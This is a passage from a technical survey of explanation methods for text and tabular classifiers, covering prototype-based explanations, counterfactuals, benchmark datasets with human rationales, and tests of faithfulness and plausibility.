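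This test measures plausibility. It is fairly easy, since a random prototype may express the opposite sentiment. Even so, people often disagreed with the model's choice of the most similar sentence.

Some newer language models use the term "prototype" for something other than a case. In *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026), prototypes are learned parameter vectors, some of which come to represent concepts such as "woman". *Prototype Language Models* (2026) interprets its prototypes partly through the training texts that activate them, and uses another language model to name them.

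### The unexplained resemblance

The main objection to showing a similar case is that the reader doesn't learn which resemblance mattered to the classifier. "The soup was good" and "The food was not bad, in fact good" are both about food, both have a positive tone, and both contain the word "good", but only the shared word matters to the three-word classifier.

Hase and Bansal tried to solve this by adding a score for each word or column. The score measures how much the similarity to the chosen prototype drops when that word or column is missing. The user sees the class score, the closest prototype and up to six of these scores, if they are large enough.

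In the running example, removing "good" lowers the similarity to "The soup was good" from 0.135 to 0.002, so "good" scores +0.13. Removing "not" raises the similarity to 0.37, so "not" scores −0.23, and so does "bad". The scores correctly show that "good" links the two reviews. But they measure resemblance to one prototype, not support for a class. A reader could easily take the negative scores for "not" and "bad" as evidence against a positive label, even though both words have positive Shapley values.

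They also don't show what happens when another prototype becomes the closest match. Without "good", the review matches "The service was not bad" exactly and stays positive, which the explanation gives the reader no reason to expect.

The scores worked well for the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". The closest prototype was "*Murders by Numbers* isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget", and the important words were "but" and "funny". A reader could see that both sentences soften a criticism. For "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", however, the closest prototype was a long sentence praising a first-time director, and no word had a large enough score to show. Hase and Bansal write that this leaves the reader "without a clear sense of why this was the most similar prototype". Prototypes helped people in some of their tests,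 but Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods must point out which shared features matter to the decision.

### Prototypical parts in texts

A more direct answer is to compare parts instead of whole cases. Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, object that a whole-sentence prototype can't do justice to a review such as "The visuals were stunning, but the plot was too predictable". Their network, ProtoLens, looks for a separate fragment of the review for each prototype:

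1. It encodes short runs of words from the review and compares each with the prototype.
2. It finds where in the review the similarity is highest and selects the text around that point.
3. It compares the selected text with the prototype again.
4. A logistic regression combines the similarities to all the prototypes into a prediction.

During training, ProtoLens also moves each prototype towards the three most similar sentences from a pool of typical training sentences. The user sees those sentences beside the selected fragment. In one positive review, ProtoLens matched "highly entertaining flick" with a prototype whose sentences included "This is a very entertaining film with lots of comedy and plenty of laughs". The similarity was 0.71 and the prototype's weight was 0.99. ProtoLens was more accurate than ProSeNet and three other models on all five datasets, scoring 90.3% on IMDB film reviews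 against ProSeNet's 86.3%. *ProtoSiTex* (2025) also works with parts of sentences, for texts that need several labels.

This narrows down what resembled what, but doesn't always settle it. In a negative review, ProtoLens selected "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours". One of the matching training sentences was "In fact, I stopped watching it halfway through, which is something I rarely do", although the two viewers did opposite things. The network may have responded to reluctance, or to any mention of how long someone watched. The explanation is compatible with both, but they would lead to different predictions for a viewer who happily watched a film to the end.

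### Prototypical parts in tables

In a table, a prototypical part is a few columns with particular values. Karolczak and Stefanowski's *Overlooked and Underutilized* gives the example of an income between $15,000 and $25,000 with debt above $5,000, which together could represent "financial instability". The reader doesn't have to compare whole rows and can see which values are supposed to matter. A prototypical part resembles an anchor but can match an input to any degree, whereas an anchor either applies or doesn't and has a measured precision.

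Karolczak and Stefanowski had already built a network of this kind, MEDIC, for medical data. It learns how to cut each numerical column into three intervals and which columns to group into parts. It then encodes the parts and compares them with prototypes, which it finally replaces with parts of real patients' records. On liver cirrhosis data, it ended up with 14 distinct parts. It predicted about as well as standard methods on three medical datasets.

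Their worked example shows that readable parts don't guarantee a readable resemblance. MEDIC predicted that one patient would die, and the part with the second-highest similarity (0.846) had four conditions. The patient met only one of them:

| Condition in the part | Patient's value | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No enlarged liver | Enlarged liver | No |
| No spider-like blood vessels on the skin | None | Yes |
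| Cholesterol of at least 667 | 370 | No |
| Copper of at least 103.76 | 42 | No |

The five most similar parts all included "no enlarged liver", although the patient's liver was enlarged. The MEDIC paper nevertheless lists the absence of an enlarged liver among the signals that contributed to the prediction. The mismatch probably arises because MEDIC measures similarity by comparing encodings, not by counting how many conditions a patient meets. A doctor who read the parts as a description of this patient would be wrong about her liver, her cholesterol and her copper level.

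In the later paper, Karolczak and Stefanowski write that nobody has yet successfully extracted prototypical parts from tables, and they count MEDIC among the preliminary attempts. Image networks can use patches of neighbouring pixels as parts, but the columns of a table have no natural order and mix numbers with categories. In tables with many columns, distances between rows also become too similar to be useful. Earlier methods either need people to define concepts by hand or identify columns without showing which values matter. MEDIC depends on ranges like those doctors use for laboratory tests, which many other fields lack.

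Researchers also have no good way to check the parts that a network finds in tabular data. People can see whether an image patch shows a beak, but they can't easily judge whether a combination of columns is a real pattern or a coincidence. Karolczak and Stefanowski propose using artificial tables with known concepts built in to measure whether a network recovers them.

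## The case for the smallest change that flips the prediction

Counterfactual explanations identify small changes that would have flipped a prediction, which explains why the classifier chose one class and not another. They may also show a person what to do differently, such as earn $5,000 more to get a loan.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the best-known case for this unit in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They explain a person's score p by giving the values of certain variables that led to it, along with other values that would have led to score p′ if everything else had stayed the same. They named three uses for these explanations: understanding a decision, contesting it, and getting a better result next time. None of these requires the person to follow the classifier's internal logic.

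A counterfactual is also easy to check. Anyone who can run the classifier can try the changed input and see whether the prediction flips, whereas LIME's weights only approximate what the classifier does.

### Wachter's objective

To find a counterfactual x′ for a row x, Wachter and colleagues solve

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired score and d measures the distance between the two rows. In practice the software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck on a poor answer, so it starts from several random rows and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

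The distance they recommend is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of column k, the typical distance of its values from their median. Dividing by it makes a change cheaper in a column that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squares, tends to concentrate the change in a few columns.

The smallest change depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, one student needed an earlier grade average of 8.4 and another needed −1.6. With the distance they recommend, the grade averages stayed the same and the explanations read like "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average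 predicted score".

For the two Black students in the example, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race didn't matter, because it describes only one of the ways to change the prediction.

### Choosing the change in a table

*CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) lists four requirements for a counterfactual: it should flip the prediction, stay close to the original row, look like a real row and change few columns. The paper adds that there is usually no single best answer. For a person who works 40 hours a week, the prediction might flip if they worked 60 hours, which changes one column a lot, or if they worked 45 and finished a degree, which changes two columns by smaller amounts.

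Most methods also let the user fix some columns, such as race, and let others, such as age, change in only one direction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes exact solvers that accept these restrictions and a separate penalty for changing each column. These solvers can prove that no smaller change would flip the prediction, while other methods may fail to find a counterfactual even when one exists.

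In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) let people choose the ranges themselves. Seventy people completed a game about feeding a fictional alien, and explanations from a method called UFCE improved performance. Players also relied on UFCE's suggestions more than on those of DiCE, a widely used method. Both methods let players set the ranges, so that choice can't explain why they relied on UFCE more.

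DiCE returns several counterfactuals and rewards them for differing from each other. Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* that the usual diversity score for two counterfactuals at distance D is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². The score is 0 when they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and close to 1 when they are far apart. But counterfactuals that are far apart can't all be close to the original row, so the method has to balance diversity against closeness to that row.

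### Choosing the change in a text

The simplest edit to a text is deletion. Wachter and colleagues describe an early method by Martens and Provost that removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling the pages as adult content. But deletion can't explain every prediction. Making the three-word classifier label "The food was bad" positive requires adding a word, such as "not", or replacing one, such as "bad" with "good".

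Researchers now often ask a language model to rewrite the text. The instructions in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) give the example of turning "I love this movie" into "I dislike this movie". The results read naturally but may be far from minimal. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model labels "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" negative and then has to reverse the label with minimal changes. Its rewrite, "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", keeps four of the eleven words, so a reader can't tell which changes mattered.

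A rewrite that sounds positive to people may also fail to flip the classifier's prediction. The three-word classifier labels both of those sentences negative because neither contains any of its words. *iFlip* (2026) reports that a single rewrite often fails in this way. Its method has the language model try repeatedly, with feedback that includes the classifier's confidence and the words with high attributions.

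### The decision-boundary method

Hase and Bansal adapted a method from image classification to text and tables. It shows a counterfactual together with a path that leads to it:

1. Make 10,000 altered copies of the input. In a table, give one to three columns new random values. In a text, replace some words with words of similar meaning.
2. Keep the copies that get the opposite prediction.
3. Choose the copy with the fewest edits. If several tie, take the one that the network represents most similarly to the original.
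4. Apply its edits one at a time, always choosing the edit that least changes the evidence margin, which is the positive class's score minus the negative class's.
5. Show the input, the steps and the margin at each step. If there are more than four steps, show only the last four.

The most consequential edits tend to come last in the path, and the margins show how much each edit contributes. But the method only chooses among the copies it sampled, so a smaller change may exist.

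The method changed the positive review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events". Changing "bittersweet" to "sappy" is informative, but no reviewer would write "simple in link". Hase and Bansal, who also tested the method on people, acknowledge that such edits often produce wording that no real review would contain. They argue that the edits are still worth studying because the classifier will handle such inputs in some way.

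### Two answers for one review

"The food was not bad, in fact good" has no counterfactual that deletes a single word. The three-word classifier gives these labels:

| Words deleted | Remaining text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| good | The food was not bad, in fact | 1 |
| not | The food was bad, in fact good | 1 |
| bad | The food was not, in fact good | 1 |
| not, bad | The food was, in fact good | 1 |
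| good, not | The food was bad, in fact | 0 |
| good, bad | The food was not, in fact | 0 |

The smallest changes that flip the prediction are deleting both "good" and "not", or deleting both "good" and "bad". The two changes are equally small, and the classifier provides no basis for choosing between them.

Software that reports only the first answer leaves out "bad", and a reader might conclude that the classifier ignores that word. A path can also mislead, by making the last word deleted appear solely responsible for the change in label. Deleting either "good" or "not" first leaves the label at 1, and deleting the other word then changes it to 0.

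Seeing both answers solves these problems. If the reader knows that the list is complete and that further deletions never make the review positive again, the two answers determine the label for every combination of the three words. The anchor {good} and the three Shapley values don't contain that much information.

A complete list of the smallest changes that flip a prediction can quickly become too long, though. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains both words of at least one of ten pairs, and negative otherwise. If the pairs share no words and a review contains all ten, the smallest change that makes it negative is to delete one word from each pair. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to do this.

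Someone has to choose which counterfactuals to show. Wachter and colleagues suggest a varied set, chosen with the person's circumstances in mind, because a single counterfactual might change only something the person can't alter.

### Points and ranges

Each counterfactual so far is a single point, with one value for every column. People can rarely match those values exactly, and a point doesn't show how far they can vary before the prediction changes back. A region gives a range for each column instead.

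VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared single-point and region explanations in an online study with 252 people. A classifier had rejected loan applications based on four columns: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the term. In one example, the point set the applicant's income at $854, while the region allowed $412 to $1,013. Such a region is in effect an if-then rule for the opposite prediction, like LORE's counterfactual rules, but with a guarantee that the classifier will approve any application within all four ranges.

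Each person saw only points or only regions, shown as numbers in a table, as sentences or on number lines, which made six groups. Everyone answered twelve questions:

- Four asked which change would be most likely to get an application approved.
- Four asked whether a new application would succeed.
- Four asked which column of an approved application, if changed slightly, would be most likely to cause a rejection.

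| Average score | Points | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Predictions made with high confidence, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The form of presentation had no clear effect on understanding, but people took an average of 6.0 minutes with number lines and 8.2 minutes with sentences.

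The participants' comments help explain the gap. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 judged applications by how close they came to the point. This is unreliable because a nearby application can still fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Of the 127 who saw regions, 59 checked whether the values fell within the ranges, and only 14 relied on closeness.

The effect is large, but regions contain more information than points, and that extra information helped people answer the questions. The study had no group without explanations. Guessing would probably score about 4 out of 12, so the point explanations may have taught people very little. The study also used only four columns, and checking ranges would be harder with forty.

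Neither format explained why those values would change the classifier's prediction. In their comments, 69 of the 252 participants expressed confusion about this, especially when an explanation recommended something counterintuitive, such as asking for a larger loan.

### Changes that could not happen

The smallest change that flips a prediction may describe something impossible. Wachter and colleagues point out that nearly the same calculation produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. In images, people can barely see the alterations, which seem to work because they place the image slightly outside the range of real images. A very small counterfactual may therefore reveal a quirk of the classifier rather than a reason anyone could use.

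The problem is common in tabular data too. Asael and colleagues checked DiCE's counterfactuals against logical rules that hold throughout a dataset, such as that nobody under 17 has a doctorate. On four datasets, between 55.9% and 100% of the counterfactuals broke at least one rule. Their remedy moves each counterfactual to the nearest row that satisfies all the rules, checks whether the prediction still flips, and searches further if it doesn't. This removed every violation and, on most datasets, worsened distance by less than 10% and diversity by about 3%.

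However, rules from data can be odd. Asael and colleagues illustrate their method with a Manhattan condo that has one bedroom, one bathroom and 679 square feet, which a classifier values at no more than $1 million. Enlarging it to 1,750 square feet flips the prediction at a distance of 1.76. But this breaks a rule that a property can't be larger than another of the same type with more bedrooms and more bathrooms, because the four-row example table contains a two-bedroom, two-bathroom condo with 1,400 square feet. The closest of the three answers that satisfy the rules, at a distance of 3.46, has 1,568 square feet, three bathrooms and only one bedroom. It seems less realistic than the rejected answer.

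People can also write the rules by hand. *PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) did this for five columns of the Adult data. Age and sex had to stay the same, education could move by only one level, and occupation and working hours could change only in limited ways. DiCE flipped the prediction for 74.2% of 1,000 people, but only 4.2% of its explanations obeyed the rules. All of PACE's explanations obeyed them, because it searches only among permitted changes, but it flipped fewer predictions. For some people, the correct answer may be that no permitted change would have flipped the prediction.

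Recent generative methods learn what real rows look like. CounterFlowNet changes one column at a time and learns to favour results that score well on all four of its requirements. Each changed column after the first multiplies the score by 0.37, which favours results with fewer changes. Users can block specific changes without retraining CounterFlowNet. On the Adult data, it changed numerical columns less than DiCE did but categorical columns more.

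*Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic rows. The method adds noise to the original row, then removes it step by step while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the other class. On the Adult data, it flipped 94% of predictions, compared with 57% for Wachter's method, and its rows looked more typical of the target class. But they were about three times as far from the original rows by the study's measure (0.85 against 0.27).

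Other methods add requirements. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, combine experts' rules with softer rules that software infers from causal patterns in the data. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) looks for plausible changes that work for a whole set of models, so that the advice depends less on one classifier.

Plausibility can make an explanation less informative about the classifier. In one of Zhang and colleagues' lending datasets, the credit score dominated the decision and the length of the loan mattered less. The older methods tended to leave the loan's length unchanged, while the diffusion method changed both columns. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage because the resulting rows look more like real ones. But a reader who wants to know what the classifier relied on would learn more from a change to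 the credit score alone. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues in which people learned an abstract game faster from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones.

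## Benchmark datasets and tests of whether the units match the classifier's reasons

A method can produce an explanation for any prediction, and a wrong explanation looks much like a right one, so researchers need something to compare explanations with. For some datasets, people have marked the reasons for each label. Most datasets have only labels, so researchers must test the explanation on the classifier. They can also invent the data or choose a very simple classifier so that they know the right explanation in advance.

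### Texts with marked reasons

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts seven text datasets into one format, each with labels and human-marked rationales. The dataset sizes in the table are totals of the training, validation and test sets, based on the paper's own counts. Agreement between annotators is given as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

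| Dataset | Task | Examples | Average tokens | What people marked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not affect an outcome in a medical trial? | 9,889 | 4,761 | Sentences or passages | Not measured |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles | 10,671 | 3,583 | Passages | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 2,000 | 774 | Spans | 0.71 |
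| FEVER | Does the evidence support or refute a claim? | 110,190 | 327 | Sentences | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a text correct? | 32,091 | 303 | Sentences | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice questions about common sense | 10,917 | 28 | Words and short spans | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 944,816 | 16 | Words | 0.74 |

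A dataset's annotations limit which units it can test. FEVER's annotations mark sentences, so they can be used to check whether an explanation picks the right sentence, but not whether it picks the right word within that sentence. Testing pairs of phrases, as Sun and colleagues did on SNLI and FEVER, also requires annotations that link the phrases to each other.

The instructions given to annotators also affect how well an explanation matches their marks. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark words in both sentences if the sentences contradicted each other. In neutral pairs, where the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, they could mark words only in the second. An explanation that points to words in the first sentence of a neutral pair will therefore always disagree with the annotators' marks, even if the classifier used those words.

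Annotators also tend to stop once they have marked enough to justify the label. If a review praises a film in five places and the annotator marked two, an explanation that finds the other three will score badly. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive rationales for the movie reviews in the test set and for some of the texts in Evidence Inference and BoolQ.

*HateXplain* (2020) introduced rationales for hate speech, marked as words and phrases. The dataset has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three people labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech, and they often disagreed. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) gives their agreement, again corrected for chance, as 0.42 on the labels and 0.49 on the rationales. The figures were 0.75 and 0.62 for 7,000 Instagram comments in Portuguese, which two experts sorted into only two classes.

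Some of HateXplain's labels may be wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a classifier disagreed with the label. They judged 335 of the labels problematic, or 17% of the 1,922 posts in the test set. They reviewed only disagreements, so the check doesn't measure the error rate among the other posts. If a label is wrong, the words annotators marked to justify it are a poor standard for judging explanations.

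Such data are also scarce outside English. *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds word-level rationales for hate speech in Hindi and Telugu, as well as more in English.

### Texts and tables with labels only

Many experiments use texts without marked reasons, such as Hase and Bansal's movie review excerpts or reviews from Yelp. IMDB, a common choice, has 50,000 film reviews, half of them positive. It includes only reviews scored at most 4 or at least 7 out of 10 (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable AI for Text Classification*). Leaving out lukewarm reviews makes the task easier and probably makes classifiers more confident than they would be on reviews in general.

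For tables, the same few datasets appear again and again. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, include these four in a software package for testing attribution methods:

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | Usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | 13 | Predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 7 | Predict whether a defendant will reoffend |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | Predict whether a borrower is a good credit risk |
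| HELOC | 9,871 | 23 | Predict whether a homeowner will repay a line of credit |

Dataset sizes vary with how researchers prepare the data. Patel used 12 columns and 48,842 rows of Adult, including rows with missing values. German Credit grows from 20 columns to 60 when software replaces each categorical column with yes/no columns.

None of these tables comes with human-marked reasons, and it is hard to see how they could. Someone who labels a review reads it first, so she can mark the words that persuaded her. The labels in Adult come from incomes recorded in a census, not from anyone reading the rows. An annotator who saw only a person's age, education and occupation couldn't be sure whether that person earned more than $50,000. She could mark the columns she would use to guess, but they would explain her guess rather than the label.

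Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and Patel cites criticism by Ding and colleagues that its $50,000 threshold is arbitrary, its categories are dated and it is a doubtful basis for conclusions about fairness. Two of its columns, which Patel removed, can also distort tests of explanations. One is a sampling weight, which gives the number of people a row represents and doesn't describe the person in it. The other repeats the education column as a number, so a classifier can use either column, and an explanation may split the credit between them.

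Researchers can still use old data to test whether an explanation matches a classifier, since the explanation only has to match how the classifier makes its predictions. The age of the data matters more when they use Adult to show that an explanation has revealed something about income or discrimination.

### Tables with known answers

Researchers can invent a table and the rule that sets its labels, then check whether an explanation points to the columns used in the rule. Agarwal and colleagues explain that a correct explanation can fail this test, because the known answer describes the data and not the classifier. Suppose only columns A and B affect the label, but column C closely follows A and column D closely follows B. A classifier may learn to use C and D and still be accurate. An explanation that correctly points to C and D would then count as wrong.

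OpenXAI's synthetic table has 5,000 rows and 20 numerical columns, and its design is meant to prevent this:

1. Generate well-separated clusters of rows. Within each cluster, the columns vary independently.
2. For each cluster k, choose at random which columns matter (mₖᵢ = 1) and which don't (mₖᵢ = 0), and give each column i a random weight wₖᵢ.
3. Set the label of a row x in that cluster from the sum Σ mₖᵢ wₖᵢ xᵢ.

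The correct explanation for every row in a cluster is the set of columns that matter in that cluster. Because no column can replace another, Agarwal and colleagues could prove that any accurate classifier trained on the table must follow the same rule. The proof doesn't apply to a classifier that has learned the rule badly.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) finds that most tests with synthetic tables are still limited because they either define the right answer independently of the model or work only for particular explanation methods.

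People who know exactly how a classifier works may still disagree about the right explanation. Agarwal and colleagues tested attribution methods on logistic regression, a model that multiplies each column by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. They ranked the columns by coefficient and measured how many of the top columns each method also ranked at the top.

| Method | HELOC | Adult |
|---|---|---|
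| Gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| SHAP | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.19 |

SHAP looks barely better than chance, but its ranking can differ from that of the coefficients and still be correct, because the two measure different things. Suppose the model's score is 3*a* + *b*, and an applicant has an average value for *a* and a value for *b* that is five above average. The coefficients rank *a* first because the score is most sensitive to it. SHAP assigns 0 to *a* and 5 to *b* because only *b* makes this applicant's score differ from the average.

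The gradient's perfect score was also guaranteed, because in logistic regression the gradient is the list of coefficients multiplied by a common factor, so its ranking has to match theirs. Integrated gradients also scored 1.00, probably because the version in OpenXAI leaves out the usual multiplication by the distance from a baseline. With that multiplication, its results should be more like SHAP's.

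### Agreement with people

When people have marked the reasons in a text, the simplest test measures how much an explanation overlaps with what they marked. DeYoung and colleagues divide the number of tokens in both the explanation and the marked text by the number in either, and count a match if the result is above 0.5. If a person marked "not bad" and a method chose "bad, in fact", the two share one token out of four, so this isn't a match. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every marked token ranks above every unmarked one.

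These are tests of plausibility, and a classifier can pass them while reasoning badly. The three-word classifier labels a review positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad", so it wrongly labels "The food was bad, not good" positive. A faithful explanation would highlight "bad", "not" and "good", the same three words a person would mark if asked why the review is negative. The overlap is perfect, although the person and the classifier used the words differently and reached opposite conclusions.

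A low score is just as hard to interpret. If a classifier relies on something no person would mark, such as the header words in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup posts, a faithful explanation should differ from human annotations.

### Deleting the important words

The usual way to test faithfulness is to delete the words in an explanation and run the classifier again. DeYoung and colleagues define two measures, where m(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to its original prediction, r is the set of words in the explanation, and x∖r is the text without them:

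comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness is high if the prediction depends on the chosen words. Sufficiency is low, which is good, if those words alone are enough for the prediction. (On Sun and colleagues' version of the measure, a high sufficiency score was good.)

These are the scores of some possible explanations of "The food was not bad, in fact good" for the three-word classifier, with its label in place of a probability:

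| Words in the explanation | Label without them | Comprehensiveness | Label from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| not | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| good | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not, bad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not, good | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| not, bad, good | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Some of these scores are misleading. "Not" is part of the rule but scores no better than the irrelevant word "food", because it has no effect without other words. "Good" alone is the anchor for this review and is perfectly sufficient, but its comprehensiveness is zero. "Not" and "good" together get perfect scores on both measures, even though they leave out "bad". An explanation can therefore pass both tests without containing every word in the rule.

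The whole review would also get perfect scores, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues handle this for methods that score every token by testing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaging the results. They compared three ways of scoring tokens. For the movie reviews, the results were:

| Scores from | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
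|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, but LIME was usually the most faithful method, with the best comprehensiveness on six datasets and the best sufficiency on six. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME came first on all three measures, so the method that agrees best with people is sometimes also the most faithful.

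LIME has an advantage here, though, because it also chooses its words by deleting text. A method that works differently, such as the gradient, could correctly explain the prediction on the original text and still do worse.

A more basic problem is that deletion creates odd inputs. If a neural network's confidence falls when words are deleted, those words may have mattered, or the network may handle broken text badly. The three-word classifier doesn't have this problem because it only checks whether certain words are present, but it can be understood without a deletion test.

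For tables, the equivalent test in OpenXAI perturbs the columns an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the predicted probability changes. For logistic regression on HELOC, the average change was 0.076 for both LIME and the gradient, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random scores. Adding the same amount of noise to each column changes a linear score most where the coefficient is largest, so a test of this kind again favours methods that rank columns by coefficient and doesn't provide independent support for that ranking.

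### Deletion tests for large language models

One response to the problem of odd inputs is a "soft" test, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, instead of removing the top words outright. A token with a score of 0.9 is kept nine times out of ten on average. The test replaces the numbers that represent a dropped token with zeros.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test has a serious flaw. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so the output changes less and the method looks better. They showed this by explaining how the language model Llama classified IMDB reviews:

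| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method in the table except Grad-ELLM, which is Huang and Chan's own and also keeps a lot of words.

Their correction makes every method keep the same share of the text on average. It raises all of a method's scores to a power, which changes their average without changing their order. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep an average of 1.5 words out of three. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average to about 1.1 words. Huang and Chan repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarised the results as the area under the curve. They did the same for soft comprehensiveness,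 which removes the high-scoring tokens instead of keeping them.

They applied the corrected test to eight attribution methods and random scores, using two language models, Llama and Mistral, and five datasets. All eight methods beat random scores on average sufficiency for both models. The comprehensiveness results were much weaker. On SST2, a collection of short texts labelled by sentiment, random scores beat all eight methods for one model. For the other model, only Grad-ELLM beat random scores, with 0.315 against 0.312.

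Huang and Chan note that attributions generally beat random scores only when the target share was above one half. They can't tell whether the models need a lot of context to do the task or whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. Either way, this is a problem for explanations that show a reader five or ten words from a long review.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models, but for one of them this depends on a single dataset, BoolQ. Scores on BoolQ were several times higher than on the other four datasets, because removing the important words changed the output more than blanking the entire input did. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM ranks fourth for that model, behind Value Zeroing, attention and the gradient-based method DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan acknowledge that they designed Grad-ELLM to produce evenly graded scores, which suit soft tests.

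The correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but Huang and Chan concede that a text with some tokens zeroed may still differ from anything people write.

### Important words and sufficient words

A classifier with a known rule avoids these problems. For a test on many reviews, Lopardo and Garreau used logistic regression on TF-IDF scores. The contribution of word j to the score of a document z is

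λⱼ φ(z)ⱼ,

where λⱼ is the word's coefficient and φ(z)ⱼ is its TF-IDF score in the document. Ranking the words by this product gives the truly most important ones.

Their index measures how well an explanation finds those words. If the anchor for a document has N words, the test compares it with the N words that contribute most, and divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either. For example, if the anchor is "good" and "food" and the two words that contribute most are "good" and "great", the overlap is 1/3. The test scores LIME's top N words the same way. The index is the average overlap across all the test documents.

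| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, index | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Anchors, index | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| LIME, seconds per explanation | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Anchors, seconds per explanation | 0.19 | 3.83 | 33.87 |

On IMDB, then, the words in an anchor were mostly not the most important ones. The results also varied widely between documents. The standard deviation for Anchors is 0.44 on Restaurants and 0.43 on Yelp, close to the highest possible with those averages. This suggests that the overlap was usually all or nothing, as it would be if most anchors were single words.

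This may be unfair to Anchors, which looks for words that are enough to keep the prediction the same, not necessarily the most important words. Suppose a review's positive score comes from "excellent" (+3), "great" (+2.5) and "fun" (+2), with "slow" (−1) against it, and the model predicts positive for any total above zero. If "fun" stays in the review, the total can't fall below +1, whatever happens to the other words. So {fun} is an anchor with a precision of 1, and so are {great} and {excellent}, which are equally short. If the software picks one of the three at random, its index will average 1/3, although every rule it gives is correct.

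The choice of classifier also suits LIME. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula implies that LIME ranks the words of a linear model by roughly the same product that this index uses as the ground truth. LIME's high scores confirm the theory in practice, but they don't show how well LIME would do on a classifier in which words interact.

In another way, the index favors Anchors. The anchor sets the number of words compared, so leaving words out doesn't lower its score. For the three-word classifier, the anchor {good} would get a perfect score if "good" ranked first, even though it omits "not" and "bad".

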